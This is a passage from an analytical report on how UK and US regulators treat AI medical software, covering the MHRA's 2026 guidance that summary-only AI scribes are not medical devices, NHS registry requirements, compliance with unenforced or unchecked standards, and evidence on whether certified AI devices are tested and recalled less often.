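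That objection is partly valid for a large insurer with its own specialists. A small insurer may not be able to get test results from a vendor that has many bigger customers, and would benefit more from a regulator with the authority to ask for them. A voluntary registry would help it least, because the vendors most reluctant to share information with customers would also be the least likely to register.

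## Should a product's stated purpose decide its duties? AI scribes in England

Under medical device law, a supplier's description of its product can decide whether any device duties apply, whereas a bank owes its customers the same duties however the supplier of its chatbot describes the product. In April 2025 NHS England began to treat AI scribes that summarise consultations as likely medical devices. Fifteen months later the MHRA said that a scribe that only summarises consultations is not a medical device.

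### How the status of scribes changed

The confusion began in February 2025 with ambiguous MHRA guidance on digital mental health products, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*. NHS England published its own guidance on scribes on 27 April. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), NHS England considered tools that only transcribe "likely not medical devices", but thought that those using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify" and so had to be registered with the MHRA.

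By June 2025 NHS England had dropped the word "likely". According to SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, any scribe that summarised consultations needed at least Class I status, and the deploying organisation or the individual clinician was liable for using a non-compliant one. NHS England wanted Class IIa for more advanced functions, such as generating diagnoses or management plans. When it invited applications to its planned registry that October, it asked every supplier for Class I registration.

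York (2026) explains in *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology Guidance 2026* that NHS England gave suppliers no warning or time to adapt, so they rushed to set up quality systems, write technical files and register. York works for a consultancy that sells help with such tasks, but he criticises the result because the haste led NHS leaders to doubt the quality of the controls. In September the government acknowledged in *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that regulatory uncertainty was holding back AI scribes.

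The MHRA said on 29 July 2026 that scribes intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. NHS England revised its guidance to match and removed its own explanation of device law.

Parliament had not changed the law. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *AVT* (2026), calls the MHRA's guidance a clarification, not a change of approach. But according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the MHRA had earlier recommended that GPs use only scribes registered as medical devices. Under the new guidance, a scribe that only summarises is not a medical device, so it would not be registered as one.

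### The nine examples

The MHRA explains its position through nine imaginary products.

| Example | What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Transcribes a consultation | No |
| **2** | Summarises a consultation | No |
| **3** | Sorts patient information into lists, such as current medications, and flags possible gaps | No |
| **4** | Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No |
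| **5** | Drafts a letter or discharge summary, using the patient's record | No |
| **6** | Summarises, with optional "generated insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| **7** | Does the same as Example 2, but its maker claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| **8** | Saves notes without review, then chooses and orders tests | Yes |
| **9** | Drafts a report from dictation and test results, and suggests diagnoses | Yes |

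In the first five, a clinician reviews the output and the product adds no clinical conclusion of its own. The distinction can be subtle. In Example 4, the software may offer the code for asthma if the doctor says "asthma", but it is not allowed to infer asthma from a description of wheezing at night.

Examples 2 and 7 describe the same software. In Example 7 the maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", and that claim alone makes it a device. The MHRA does not assign the example a class, but the claim could put it in Class IIa, because software counts as allowing direct diagnosis if its maker claims that it supports a clinician's diagnostic tasks. One sentence on a website could therefore take a product from having no device duties to needing an outside audit. The EU may be more lenient about part of the claim. York reports a recent ruling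 by the EU's Court of Justice that a promise of better patient outcomes does not by itself make a product a device.

Example 6 is the reverse, a product designed to do more than its label says. The label describes an administrative tool and includes disclaimers about clinical suggestions, but users can ask for "insights", which may include diagnoses, and the sales material promotes this feature. The MHRA disregards the disclaimers and treats the product as a medical device. Stated purpose therefore includes what a developer builds into the interface as well as what it writes on the label.

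The product in Example 8 counts as a medical device because it acts without a clinician. It decides which follow-up tests a patient needs, orders them, and saves its notes to the record unreviewed. Bristows thinks saving unreviewed notes would probably be enough to make even a simple scribe a device, though the MHRA does not confirm this. In Example 9, a clinician reviews the suggested diagnoses but sees little or none of the reasoning, and so has to rely on the software.

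None of the examples quite covers a GP who types "what could this be?" into an ordinary scribe and gets an answer. The MHRA considers that misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently give a product a new purpose, but it still expects developers to design their products to stay within their stated purpose.

### Legal certainty

Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said the guidance would "remove ambiguity" and help to "unlock faster uptake of lower risk tools", according to Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology*. A rule based on purpose helps to remove ambiguity, because a developer controls its own claims and can work out whether its product counts as a medical device before selling it. A rule based on capability would be hard to apply to language models. A model that drafts referral letters can usually also propose a diagnosis, so almost any product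 built on one might count as a device.

A developer whose product closely resembles one of the first five examples now has a fairly clear answer. The consequences for a developer that fails to limit its model adequately are less clear. Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device, so it cannot directly enforce its design expectations. The MHRA might treat weak limits as an implied medical claim, which would bring the product under device law. Alternatively, the developer might fail the NHS clinical safety standard, DCB0129, and lose the right to supply the NHS.

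Buyers gain less certainty than developers, because a hospital has to compare the label, website and sales presentation with what the scribe does, and repeat the comparison when the supplier adds a feature.

In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop with developers, clinicians, academics and patient representatives as part of its AI Airlock, a programme that tries out regulation on real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of MHRA policy, reports that participants felt a product's actual function and risks should ultimately decide whether it is a device. They also had difficulty drawing the boundary. They thought "You have this disease" was medical advice and "You may have this disease" was not, but no developer can guarantee that a language model will always produce the second wording.

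They also proposed that developers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they prevent it from becoming one. Each buyer would then have less to investigate, but the MHRA could not enforce it.

### Burden in proportion to risk

In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the trade body techUK supports the guidance. It calls most scribes administrative tools and the earlier device requirement a "cautionary, interim position". It also objects to a framework that sets the same requirements for a scribe and an algorithm that reads diagnostic images.

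NHS England had asked only for Class I registration for a scribe that summarised, and kept Class IIa for products that did more. The maker of a Class I scribe still had to keep a technical file and monitor the product in use, which is a real expense for a small company, but no outside body had to examine the scribe.

The risk probably doesn't depend on the stated purpose, either. The software in Examples 2 and 7 will leave out an allergy equally often. A bold claim can increase the risk by encouraging clinicians to rely on the product, and a company that promises better diagnosis should have to prove it. But clinicians may still act on a summary that comes with no such promise. Participants at the MHRA's workshop noted that some summarising errors, such as those involving allergies, matter far more than others, and that even a low error rate can affect many patients once a product is widely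 used.

In *How to buy AVT* (2026), Dominic Pimenta, a doctor who runs the scribe company TORTUS, writes that clinicians have told the company they acted on details they had forgotten but the scribe had recorded, such as a high blood pressure reading. He counts this as a benefit, but a false reading could prompt action too. He also cites a *Fortune* report of an AI-generated summary that attributed diabetes and probable angina to a healthy man who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The man later received an invitation to diabetic screening. That product summarised records and was not a scribe, and the NHS blamed a one-off human error, but a scribe could also put a false diagnosis into a record.

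A product's stated purpose is therefore a better guide to whether it needs outside approval than to whether its developer should have to track and report errors. The MHRA's decision on whether the product is a medical device determines both, because a developer whose product is not a device has no monitoring duties under device law.

### A clinician who reviews the draft

All five non-device examples assume that a clinician will check the output. How often clinicians catch mistakes is an empirical question, but participants at the MHRA's workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking a scribe's output because the scribe is accurate. Clinician review may therefore become less useful as scribes improve.

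Some errors are also hard to spot by reading. Experts quoted in The BMJ's *AI scribes* are concerned about lossy compression, in which software discards sound classified as inessential before transcribing the rest. A clinician reading a fluent summary cannot tell that a phrase is missing unless she remembers it. Doctors and patient advocates also object that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. A watchdog warned in The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that an error the doctor misses may stay in the record until the patient notices it.

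Clinician review only partly explains which products the MHRA treats as medical devices, because clinicians also review the output in Examples 6 and 9, which are devices. Unlike the non-devices, these products offer new clinical conclusions, so the disagreement is about whether a summary contains any.

### The physicians' objections

The Royal College of Physicians calls AI scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include. If a summary omits a passing mention of chest pain, it may mislead the next doctor as badly as a wrong suggestion would. The MHRA compares scribes with software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts, which is useful to their decisions but is not a medical device. The comparison is weaker when a doctor who was not at the consultation reads the summary months later.

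The college also objects that regulators may treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them. Examples 2 and 7 confirm this. The MHRA would probably reply that the legal definition of a device leaves it little choice. The objection is really to that definition, which the national commission on healthcare AI has since recommended updating.

The college's concern about liability is harder to assess. It expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts, "rather than being shared within a regulated device framework". But hospitals already owed patients a duty of care that they could not delegate to a supplier, whether or not the scribe was a device. The larger practical loss may be that, when a scribe is not a device, device law does not require its maker to investigate faults and report them to the MHRA.

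Anne Kinderlerer, the college's digital health lead, warns that safety incidents could destroy confidence and force regulators into "a much larger correction" later. She also fears a collection of tools that cannot work together. NHS England partly addresses this by telling hospitals to buy scribes that connect to their patient records, whatever the scribes' legal status. Pimenta sells a certified scribe, but he seems right to argue that a developer still could not get a diagnostic feature certified if the feature took its information from an uncertified scribe, because nobody would have validated the input.

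### What Class I registration was worth

At least one supplier welcomed the end of the Class I requirement. Pimenta calls self-declared status a "'badge' without visible substance" and says some companies claimed it without doing the underlying work. Participants at the MHRA's workshop also worried that buyers mistook registration for a mark of quality. When NHS England published its first list of registered suppliers, two British Medical Association representatives complained that the 19 devices had "not undergone evaluation", according to The Medical Republic's *NHS gives the go ahead to 19 AI scribes*.

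Class I status did carry binding duties after sale, including reporting serious incidents to the MHRA. But the MHRA's Yellow Card system, which collects safety reports from companies, staff and patients, received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026, according to HSJ, a health service trade journal. These concerned incorrect information, failures to save files and patient consent. Experts told the journal that many providers did not know about the system or were too busy to use it.

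TORTUS says that its scribe alone has supported the care of more than 2.5 million patients, so five reports are poor evidence that scribes are safe. The low number suggests that device status was contributing little to safety in practice. That is a reason not to regret the loss of the Class I requirement, but also to doubt that the MHRA had tested what the requirement could achieve with better reporting.

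### The suppliers that paid for Class IIa

A few companies had gone beyond self-declaration. Scarlet, an approved body, issued TORTUS's scribe a Class IIa certificate on 24 June 2026, five weeks before the MHRA published its guidance. It was the first scribe to get one under UK rules. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announces a Class IIa certificate for its scribe under EU rules. Great Britain will accept that certificate until 30 June 2028, according to iatroX's *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026 (Living Reference)* (2026).

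TORTUS is close to a real-life Example 7. Its certified purpose, quoted in its press release (TORTUS, 2026), is to be a "clinical decision support tool" that assists professionals "in the diagnostic pathway". It does this by producing transcripts, summaries, letters and codes, all of which a clinician must approve. Months earlier, the company had declared the product Class I. X-on's *TORTUS achieves UKCA Class IIa certification* assures GP practices using X-on's version that the product will work as before.

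Tandem justifies the higher class differently, reasoning that later decisions about the patient are based on the note. This is similar to the Royal College of Physicians' argument. European practice is not settled, however. York finds scribes on sale in the EU as non-devices, Class I devices and Class IIa devices.

TORTUS says its certificate took about £1.5 million and two years of work, including 130 documents. The new guidance reduced the return on that investment, because a competitor can now offer the NHS the same summaries and letters without even a Class I declaration. Pimenta concedes that the cost is a barrier to entry and that a reasonable person could find it disproportionate for a tool that only drafts notes, but he argues that certification is meant to be a barrier.

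Device certification still has some advantages. NHS buyers can make it a condition of purchase, as techUK points out, and a certified company can build on its existing evidence when it adds diagnostic features, while a rival would have to start again. But these advantages depend on demand from individual buyers, whereas previously every supplier seeking a place on the registry had to be at least Class I. York describes how companies can remove their products from the MHRA's register, though he thinks device status may still help them with investors and procurement.

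The registry's growth hints at the effect on competitors. It gained only one supplier between late April and Pimenta's count after the guidance came out, then six more by 8 October. Some of the newcomers may have applied because NHS England had relaxed the Class I requirement, and others because it was planning national support for adoption.

### Duties that remain

A developer whose scribe is not a medical device must still comply with DCB0129 and data protection law. To join the registry, it also needs safeguards that keep the scribe within its intended use.

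NHS England expects hospitals and GP practices to complete the DCB0160 safety documents, assess the effect on data protection, train staff and audit the accuracy of notes. They should collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These requirements also apply during pilots, which may last no more than four months. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, can check whether staff have had training and know how to report problems.

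In their joint letter of 29 July, NHS England and the MHRA also asked boards to set up processes to review any change in function that might alter a scribe's legal status. Pimenta counts 18 such expectations and argues that an approved body has already done most of this work for a Class IIa product. He estimates that a trust without a Class IIa product would need two or three full-time staff, at a six-figure annual cost. He probably overstates the saving, since NHS England addresses its expectations to every trust that uses a scribe and wants local monitoring even of certified scribes. An outside audit would still help most where a trust has no access to the software, for example in checking a new model before release.

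### The safety investigation

On 6 August 2026, eight days after the MHRA's guidance, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals. It found that adoption was accelerating "while the safety implications are not fully understood", and that national work had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. It also doubted that the routes for reporting AI incidents were mature enough to reveal new problems.

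HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* sets out three questions: how scribes have contributed or may contribute to patient harm, what risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for their safety, locally and nationally. The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it may reveal less about GP practices, where a doctor often works alone and has no on-site safety team.

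HSSIB's investigation may well cover certified products as well as scribes that are not medical devices. Mills & Reeve expects it to concentrate on the non-device scribes because HSSIB refers to "generic AI systems", but HSSIB uses that phrase only to describe its method of analysis. A comparison of the two groups would be valuable, though HSSIB has not promised one.

HSSIB has said it will consider the national commission's recommendations as its work progresses. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, these include contracts that spell out what the supplier and provider must each do, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility after deployment. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. NHS England's support for adoption starts with outpatient clinics, and many hospitals will probably have chosen a scribe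 before HSSIB reports.

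## Do developers follow expectations that nobody enforces?

Nobody appears to have counted how many tax products follow HMRC's AI guidance. Researchers have made similar counts for AI medical devices, AI scribes and internet-connected household products. Others have studied NHS safety standards that are legally binding but rarely checked, and their work helps separate the effect of legal force from the effect of checking.

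### AI medical devices after the 2021 principles

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes ten guiding principles that the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada identified in 2021 for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The principles are not binding. According to *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, they cover a product's whole life, and international regulators agreed a harmonised version in 2025.

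Researchers later examined how much companies disclose about such devices. They took the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 1970 and December 2024, and scored each on 17 categories of information about how the company developed the model and how well it performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance.

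Scores improved by 0.88 points after the principles came out (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The improvement was small, though chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The overall average was 3.3, so the average for the later devices can hardly have been much above 4.

A before-and-after comparison like this shows that summaries changed, but not that the principles caused the change. Different companies were applying by then, with different kinds of device, and medical journals and hospital buyers may also have begun to expect more information. If scores had been rising every year since 2015, devices cleared after 2021 would have scored higher even if the regulators had published nothing. The comparison could also understate the principles' effect, because a company that applied in 2022 had probably designed and tested its device before it saw them.

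The principles address every developer of a machine learning device, so there is no obvious control group. Researchers could at least check whether scores jumped after 2021 or kept rising at the same pace as before.

The summaries are also an incomplete record of what developers do. A company might test its model on a wide range of patients and send the results to the FDA, but leave them out of the summary. UpDoc's summary does not mention its language model. A low score is good evidence that outsiders lack information, but weaker evidence that the developer ignored the principles.

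Products that have passed binding approval are not necessarily much more open. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, looked for public information on 14 AI radiology products certified in the EU as Class IIb. They scored each product on 55 questions, using websites, scientific papers and database entries, and gave half marks for partial answers. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. They found some performance results for ten products but a disclosure of potential harms for only one, and they found no explanation of how any maker monitored its product for bias.

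The sample was small, one researcher did the scoring, and the team spent no more than ten minutes on each vendor's website. Even so, the result is not surprising, because EU law made these developers show evidence to a notified body rather than to the public. Developers may comply fully with a binding rule and still publish very little beyond what it requires.

### Scribes that claimed to be medical devices

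NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes was more specific than the 2021 principles. A developer whose scribe summarised consultations could tell fairly easily that NHS England expected it to register the product with the MHRA.

About six months later, between 1 and 15 November, researchers looked for every scribe they could find online. Their audit, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, identified 118 products using search engines, NHS procurement portals, commercial catalogues, suppliers' own material and the MHRA's register. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, and the researchers definitely found six of those on the register, under the same company or a clearly linked one. The other three may have registered under an unfamiliar name or claimed a status they did not have, and a GP choosing a scribe would have had the same difficulty telling which.

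The other 109 developers were not necessarily ignoring a legal duty. The researchers counted public claims, so they could have missed a developer that had registered its scribe without saying so publicly. They also included products that only transcribe, which NHS England had never considered likely to be medical devices, and 15 that UK users could not access. Only 46 products were clearly available in the UK or the NHS. The audit's four availability categories add up to 121, three more than the number of products, so these figures are not exact. But even if all nine products with public claims were among those 46, they would make up only about a fifth.

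The MHRA's July 2026 guidance further weakens the case against these developers, because many of those that had disregarded NHS England's interpretation turned out to have been within the law. Some may have concluded from legal advice that they did not need to register. The audit therefore shows that few developers publicly adopted NHS England's view, but it does not show how many would ignore guidance they believed to be correct.

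The audit found far more statements about data protection, which accompanied 88 of the products, perhaps because data protection law applies to almost every company that handles personal data and customers routinely ask about it. The researchers rarely found evidence to support these statements, such as an assessment of the risks to patients' data. A developer can write a privacy statement in an afternoon, so the high number may be due as much to how easy it is to comply as to the force of the law.

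### When registration became a condition of listing

Three days before the audit began, NHS England made Class I status a condition of joining its planned registry. By mid-January it had listed 19 suppliers that, as HTN put it, had "evidenced the criteria". At first sight, the prospect of reaching NHS buyers had led to more compliance in eleven weeks than guidance had in six months.

The two counts measure different things. The researchers counted products and relied on companies' public statements, whereas the registry counts suppliers that sent documents to the NHS hub. Some listed suppliers, such as TORTUS and X-on, share a product. Suppliers had to meet the Class I condition to be listed, so the compliance of all 19 is not evidence about companies that never applied.

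It would be useful to know how many developers registered with the MHRA because of the announcement. If the six scribes that the researchers found in November all belonged to suppliers on the January list, the other 13 suppliers either registered between November and January or were already registered without making it clear to customers. Registration dates would show which, but the published list does not give them.

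York's account of suppliers rushing to register suggests that at least some developers responded to NHS England's demands, but it does not separate the effect of the registry from that of the earlier guidance. The registry was plausibly the stronger influence, because a developer could ignore the guidance with little consequence while its competitors did the same, but would lose sales if NHS buyers consulted a list that named only its competitors.

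The registry's reach was still limited. NHS England reopened it to applications on 3 February, and Digital Health reported that the total had risen only to 23 by 28 April. The increase might have been larger if access to buyers were enough to bring in most of the market. Some developers may not have had the NHS case studies they needed to apply, and others may have had no interest in the NHS.

NHS England made a better test possible when it relaxed the Class I requirement in July 2026. Researchers could follow the original 19 on the MHRA's register to see which keep a registration that the MHRA no longer considers necessary for a simple scribe. A developer that removes its product probably registered mainly to get on the list, while one that stays may value the status for other reasons or sell features that still make its scribe a device.

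### A legal duty that nobody monitors

The NHS clinical safety standards are the opposite case, because they are binding but compliance is checked very little. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy their products. Both have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. An NHS organisation should not buy a product without the developer's safety assessment or use it without making its own. No central body monitors compliance.

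In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*) used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards how many digital products they used and how many had a safety report under each of the two clinical safety standards. Replies came from 204 organisations, and 147 gave enough information to calculate a compliance rate. The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of the products it used.

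Compliance is lower when all the products are counted together, because organisations with a lot of software tended to have lower rates. Only 17.3% of products had both reports, and about 70% had neither. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 products, so organisations can comply even with a fairly large collection of software. Sixteen had no safety report for anything they used.

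The study is much better evidence about hospitals than about developers. Hospitals had no developer's report on file for about 75% of products in use, and no report of their own for 78%. A hospital with no record of its own assessment has almost certainly failed to do one properly, but a developer may have written a report that the hospital never requested. One organisation told the researchers that it did not ask for the developer's report when buying software, expected suppliers to provide it anyway and kept no record of whether they had.

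The researchers also counted each use of a product separately. This makes sense for DCB0160, since every hospital must make its own assessment, but a developer needs only one safety case for each product. If 40 hospitals used the same product and none had the developer's report, one missing report would count 40 times. The study therefore cannot show how many developers broke the rules. Some certainly did, because when another organisation asked suppliers for the documents, it was told that none existed.

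Hospitals gave several explanations for the gaps. Some systems were older than the standards, and one organisation reviewed those systems only after a serious incident or when the software changed. Another did no clinical safety work until 2022. Some hospitals thought the standards covered only a few core systems, such as electronic patient records, which helps to explain why one trust reported three products and another reported 1,115.

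Oskrochi and colleagues relied on what organisations reported and did not judge the quality of the safety reports, some of which may have been little more than completed templates. They did not cover GP practices or examine AI products separately. Some organisations could not answer, in some cases because they had no central list of their software. These organisations probably complied less often than those that could answer, so the true rate may be lower than 25.6%.

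The researchers conclude that self-regulation is failing and recommend outside accountability, along with a central and preferably public database of developers' safety reports. With a public database, anyone could see which developers had no report, a question their study leaves open, and hospitals would not have to ask. NHS England was reviewing both standards when the researchers wrote their paper.

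### From a voluntary code to a law

The UK rules on connected consumer devices, such as smart speakers and baby monitors, began as a voluntary expectation and later became law. The government published a code of practice in 2018 and consulted in 2019 on making baseline security requirements compulsory, according to *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021). Under one guideline in the code, reproduced in *Systematic Analysis and Comparison of Security Advice as Datasets* (2022), companies should have a vulnerability disclosure policy with a public point of contact. Such a policy tells security researchers how to report a flaw and what the company will do about it.

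This expectation is unusually easy to check, because anyone can look for a policy on a company's website. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of eight annual surveys of manufacturers around the world. The UK requirement became binding in April 2024.

| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | Position in the UK |
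|---|---|---|
| **2018** | 9.7% | Voluntary code published |
| **2019** | 13.3% | Consultation on legal requirements |
| **2020** | 18.9% | Voluntary code |
| **2021** | 21.6% | Voluntary code |
| **2022** | 27.1% | Act passed, not yet in force |
| **2023** | 24.0% | Detailed regulations made, not yet in force |
| **2024** | 35.6% | In force from April |
| **2025** | 40.5% | In force |

The jump of almost 12 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 is a poor measure of the law's effect, because the researchers greatly expanded their list of manufacturers in 2023, which lowered that year's percentage. The share with a policy rose by about 4.4 points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 4.5 points a year from 2022 to 2025. In 2022 the researchers had projected the existing trend forward and expected slightly under 40% of manufacturers to have a policy by 2025, and the actual figure was 40.5%.

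The law may still have had an effect. Manufacturers had known since 2019 that legislation was likely, so some of the earlier growth may have been preparation for it. Newly added manufacturers also lower the average. Of the 68 added in 2025, only 16 had a policy. Among those already on the list, 24 adopted one that year and five lost theirs. The survey is also worldwide, and many of the companies in it may not sell in the UK.

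The content of the policies is stronger evidence that the law had an effect. The UK rules require manufacturers to say how to report a problem and when they will respond. The share of manufacturers that did both more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the UK law by name.

Panesar and colleagues also checked the manufacturers of popular products at large retailers, which have duties of their own under the UK law. At British retailers, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025, reaching 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos. It rose more at American retailers, from 45% to 77%, although the US has no equivalent law. Part of the American increase probably came from checking only the top 15 manufacturers at Walmart in 2025, down from 29 in 2024, because makers of bestsellers are more likely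 to have a policy. Large manufacturers may also have adopted one policy for all their markets because of the UK law.

Having a policy does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. The researchers found some policies hidden in the legal section of a website, where someone reporting a flaw might not look. Peloton, an exercise equipment maker, had responded to only 11% of reports within the times recommended by the platform that handles them.

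The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. According to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*, it assessed more than 100 connected products that year and checked the disclosure policies of more than 200 manufacturers. The worldwide survey covered 491, so a manufacturer selling in Britain had a real chance of being checked. It had less reason to fear a penalty, because OPSS concentrated on advice and on getting companies to correct problems. OPSS's published enforcement actions for October 2025 to March 2026 include none under the connected devices law, and its list for the previous six months has no heading for such products.

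### Legal force and the chance of being checked

The NHS safety standards are legally binding, but the median NHS organisation had both safety reports for about a quarter of its products. A similar share of connected-device manufacturers had a disclosure policy while their code was still voluntary. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that organisations can neglect a legal duty for years if nobody asks whether they have carried it out.

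There is also some evidence that developers will meet an expectation without a law if their customers check. Panesar and colleagues follow a separate group of 48 companies that sell connected products to businesses, which the UK's consumer rules do not cover. Of these, 44 (92%) had a disclosure policy. Business customers are more likely than households to ask about security before they buy. These companies may also be larger and employ more security specialists, so customers' questions are probably only part of the reason.

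The NHS registry works similarly. It cannot legally require developers to register a scribe, but it asked for proof and withheld something they wanted until they supplied it. The hub checked only whether applications were complete, but this still seems to have prompted some companies to act.

Legal force and checking are hard to separate completely, because a law gives whoever is checking a definite standard and consequences to threaten. OPSS can insist on a correction because the requirement is binding, whereas a buyer can only buy from someone else, and a household buying a smart plug is unlikely to do even that. The rise in policies with response times also suggests that a law can change the details of what companies do, including companies that already had a policy.

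Differences in effort also complicate the comparison. A manufacturer can easily publish a contact address and response times, but a hospital needs a clinician with safety training to assess every product it uses, and has to find time for this among more urgent work. Some of the low compliance with the NHS standards may therefore reflect a shortage of staff, which more frequent checks would reveal but not fix.

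A fairer test would keep the requirement the same and vary only the checking, which is possible with AI scribes. Every developer that supplies the NHS must comply with DCB0129, but only those that apply to the registry have to send the evidence to the hub. Researchers could ask suppliers on and off the registry for their safety reports and compare how many can produce one. More careful companies are probably more likely to apply, so the difference would overstate the effect of checking, but the comparison would still be better evidence than any now available.

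The present evidence suggests that the likelihood of being checked matters more than legal force for simple tasks such as registering a product or publishing a document. HMRC's AI guidance is not legally binding and compliance is unlikely to be checked, so developers will probably follow only the parts that they would have followed anyway or that their customers ask about. HMRC could test this without new powers. It already publishes lists of recognised software, and its staff could open a sample of the products each year and record how many tell users about their use of generative AI. If HMRC announced the survey in advance, some developers would probably add the notice beforehand.

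## Are certified products safer?

Regulators and buyers can get developers to register products and publish documents without making the products any safer. Certification is supposed to do more, because an accredited body or a regulator decides whether a product meets a standard. Its value depends partly on how strong the required evidence is and on whether certified products with better evidence fail less often. A hospital choosing between a certified AI scribe and an uncertified one also needs to know whether the certified one is safer. There are good data on the evidence behind certificates, some on failures, and very little comparing certified products with uncertified ones.

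Most of the data come from the FDA, which publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorised, summaries of the evidence for them, and databases of recalls and reported problems. Very few of these devices use generative AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted only two among the 691 that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Studies that use these data are therefore better evidence about certification than about language models.

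### The evidence behind FDA clearance

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It searched the FDA's public summaries for trial registration numbers and a database of medical research for published results. It linked only 34 of the devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, meaning one planned before the researchers collected their data. The true number may be slightly lower, because the paper elsewhere classifies four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve devices had results on the public register.

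Only three of the 1,357 devices had a trial whose main aim was to test whether patients did better, for example by living longer or avoiding a return to hospital. Most of the other trials measured accuracy, but an accurate tool does not necessarily help patients. Software might find more strokes on brain scans without saving anyone, if doctors would have found the same strokes in time or if treatment starts no sooner.

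The trials were also fairly small, and about three-quarters had no more than 500 participants. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Many trials excluded pregnant women, and almost all excluded children.

The number of trials is probably higher than Abulibdeh and colleagues found, because they could not open every FDA summary and would have missed trials that a company never registered or mentioned. They also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, most of which reach the market with similarly limited evidence, so their figures do not show that companies test AI devices less than other devices. The figures do show how little of the evidence is visible to the public.

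The numbers are low partly because most of the devices went through the 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical trial. Defenders of this route can reasonably argue that a trial of patient outcomes would be excessive for some software. For example, a company can test a program that measures the volume of a heart chamber by comparing its measurements with those of experts. A large trial also takes years, and as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge, the version under test may be obsolete before the trial ends. The argument is weaker for software that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients, because its benefit depends on what the staff do with the result.

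The FDA also receives information that it does not publish. The research team told AuntMinnie that the absence of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). But a hospital cannot choose between two products using evidence that only the FDA has seen. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, advises buyers to ask for the trial's registration number, what it mainly measured and which patients it excluded.

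Lin and colleagues looked at the FDA's decision summaries, which are supposed to contain the main evidence for each device. Of these summaries, 46.7% did not report the study's design, and 95.5% gave no demographic information about participants. Six devices had data from a randomised trial. The study that scored FDA summaries for transparency found similar gaps.

Lin and colleagues also compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones. The share of summaries that reported a check for demographic bias rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but the share that reported safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

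### Clinical testing and recalls

If clinical testing makes devices safer, companies should recall tested devices less often than untested ones. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* by matching 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. In a recall, the company may correct the fault or send users a warning instead of taking the product off the market.

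Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were recalled, with 182 recall events in total. Each device covered by a recall counted as a separate event, so a fault shared by five products counted five times. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

Most of the recalls involved devices with no reported clinical validation. After allowing for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3 out of every 100 devices with reported validation, for example, that would mean about 8 recalls per 100 devices without it.

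Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that not requiring clinical studies was among the most important causes of recalls. He suggested the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the company still had no public clinical data or evidence from real use.

The study gives less support to the idea that companies need prospective trials in particular. Recalled devices with no validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 2.0 for those tested prospectively and 1.9 for those tested only on existing records, a much cheaper method. The numbers are small, but they give no sign that the more demanding test prevented more recalls.

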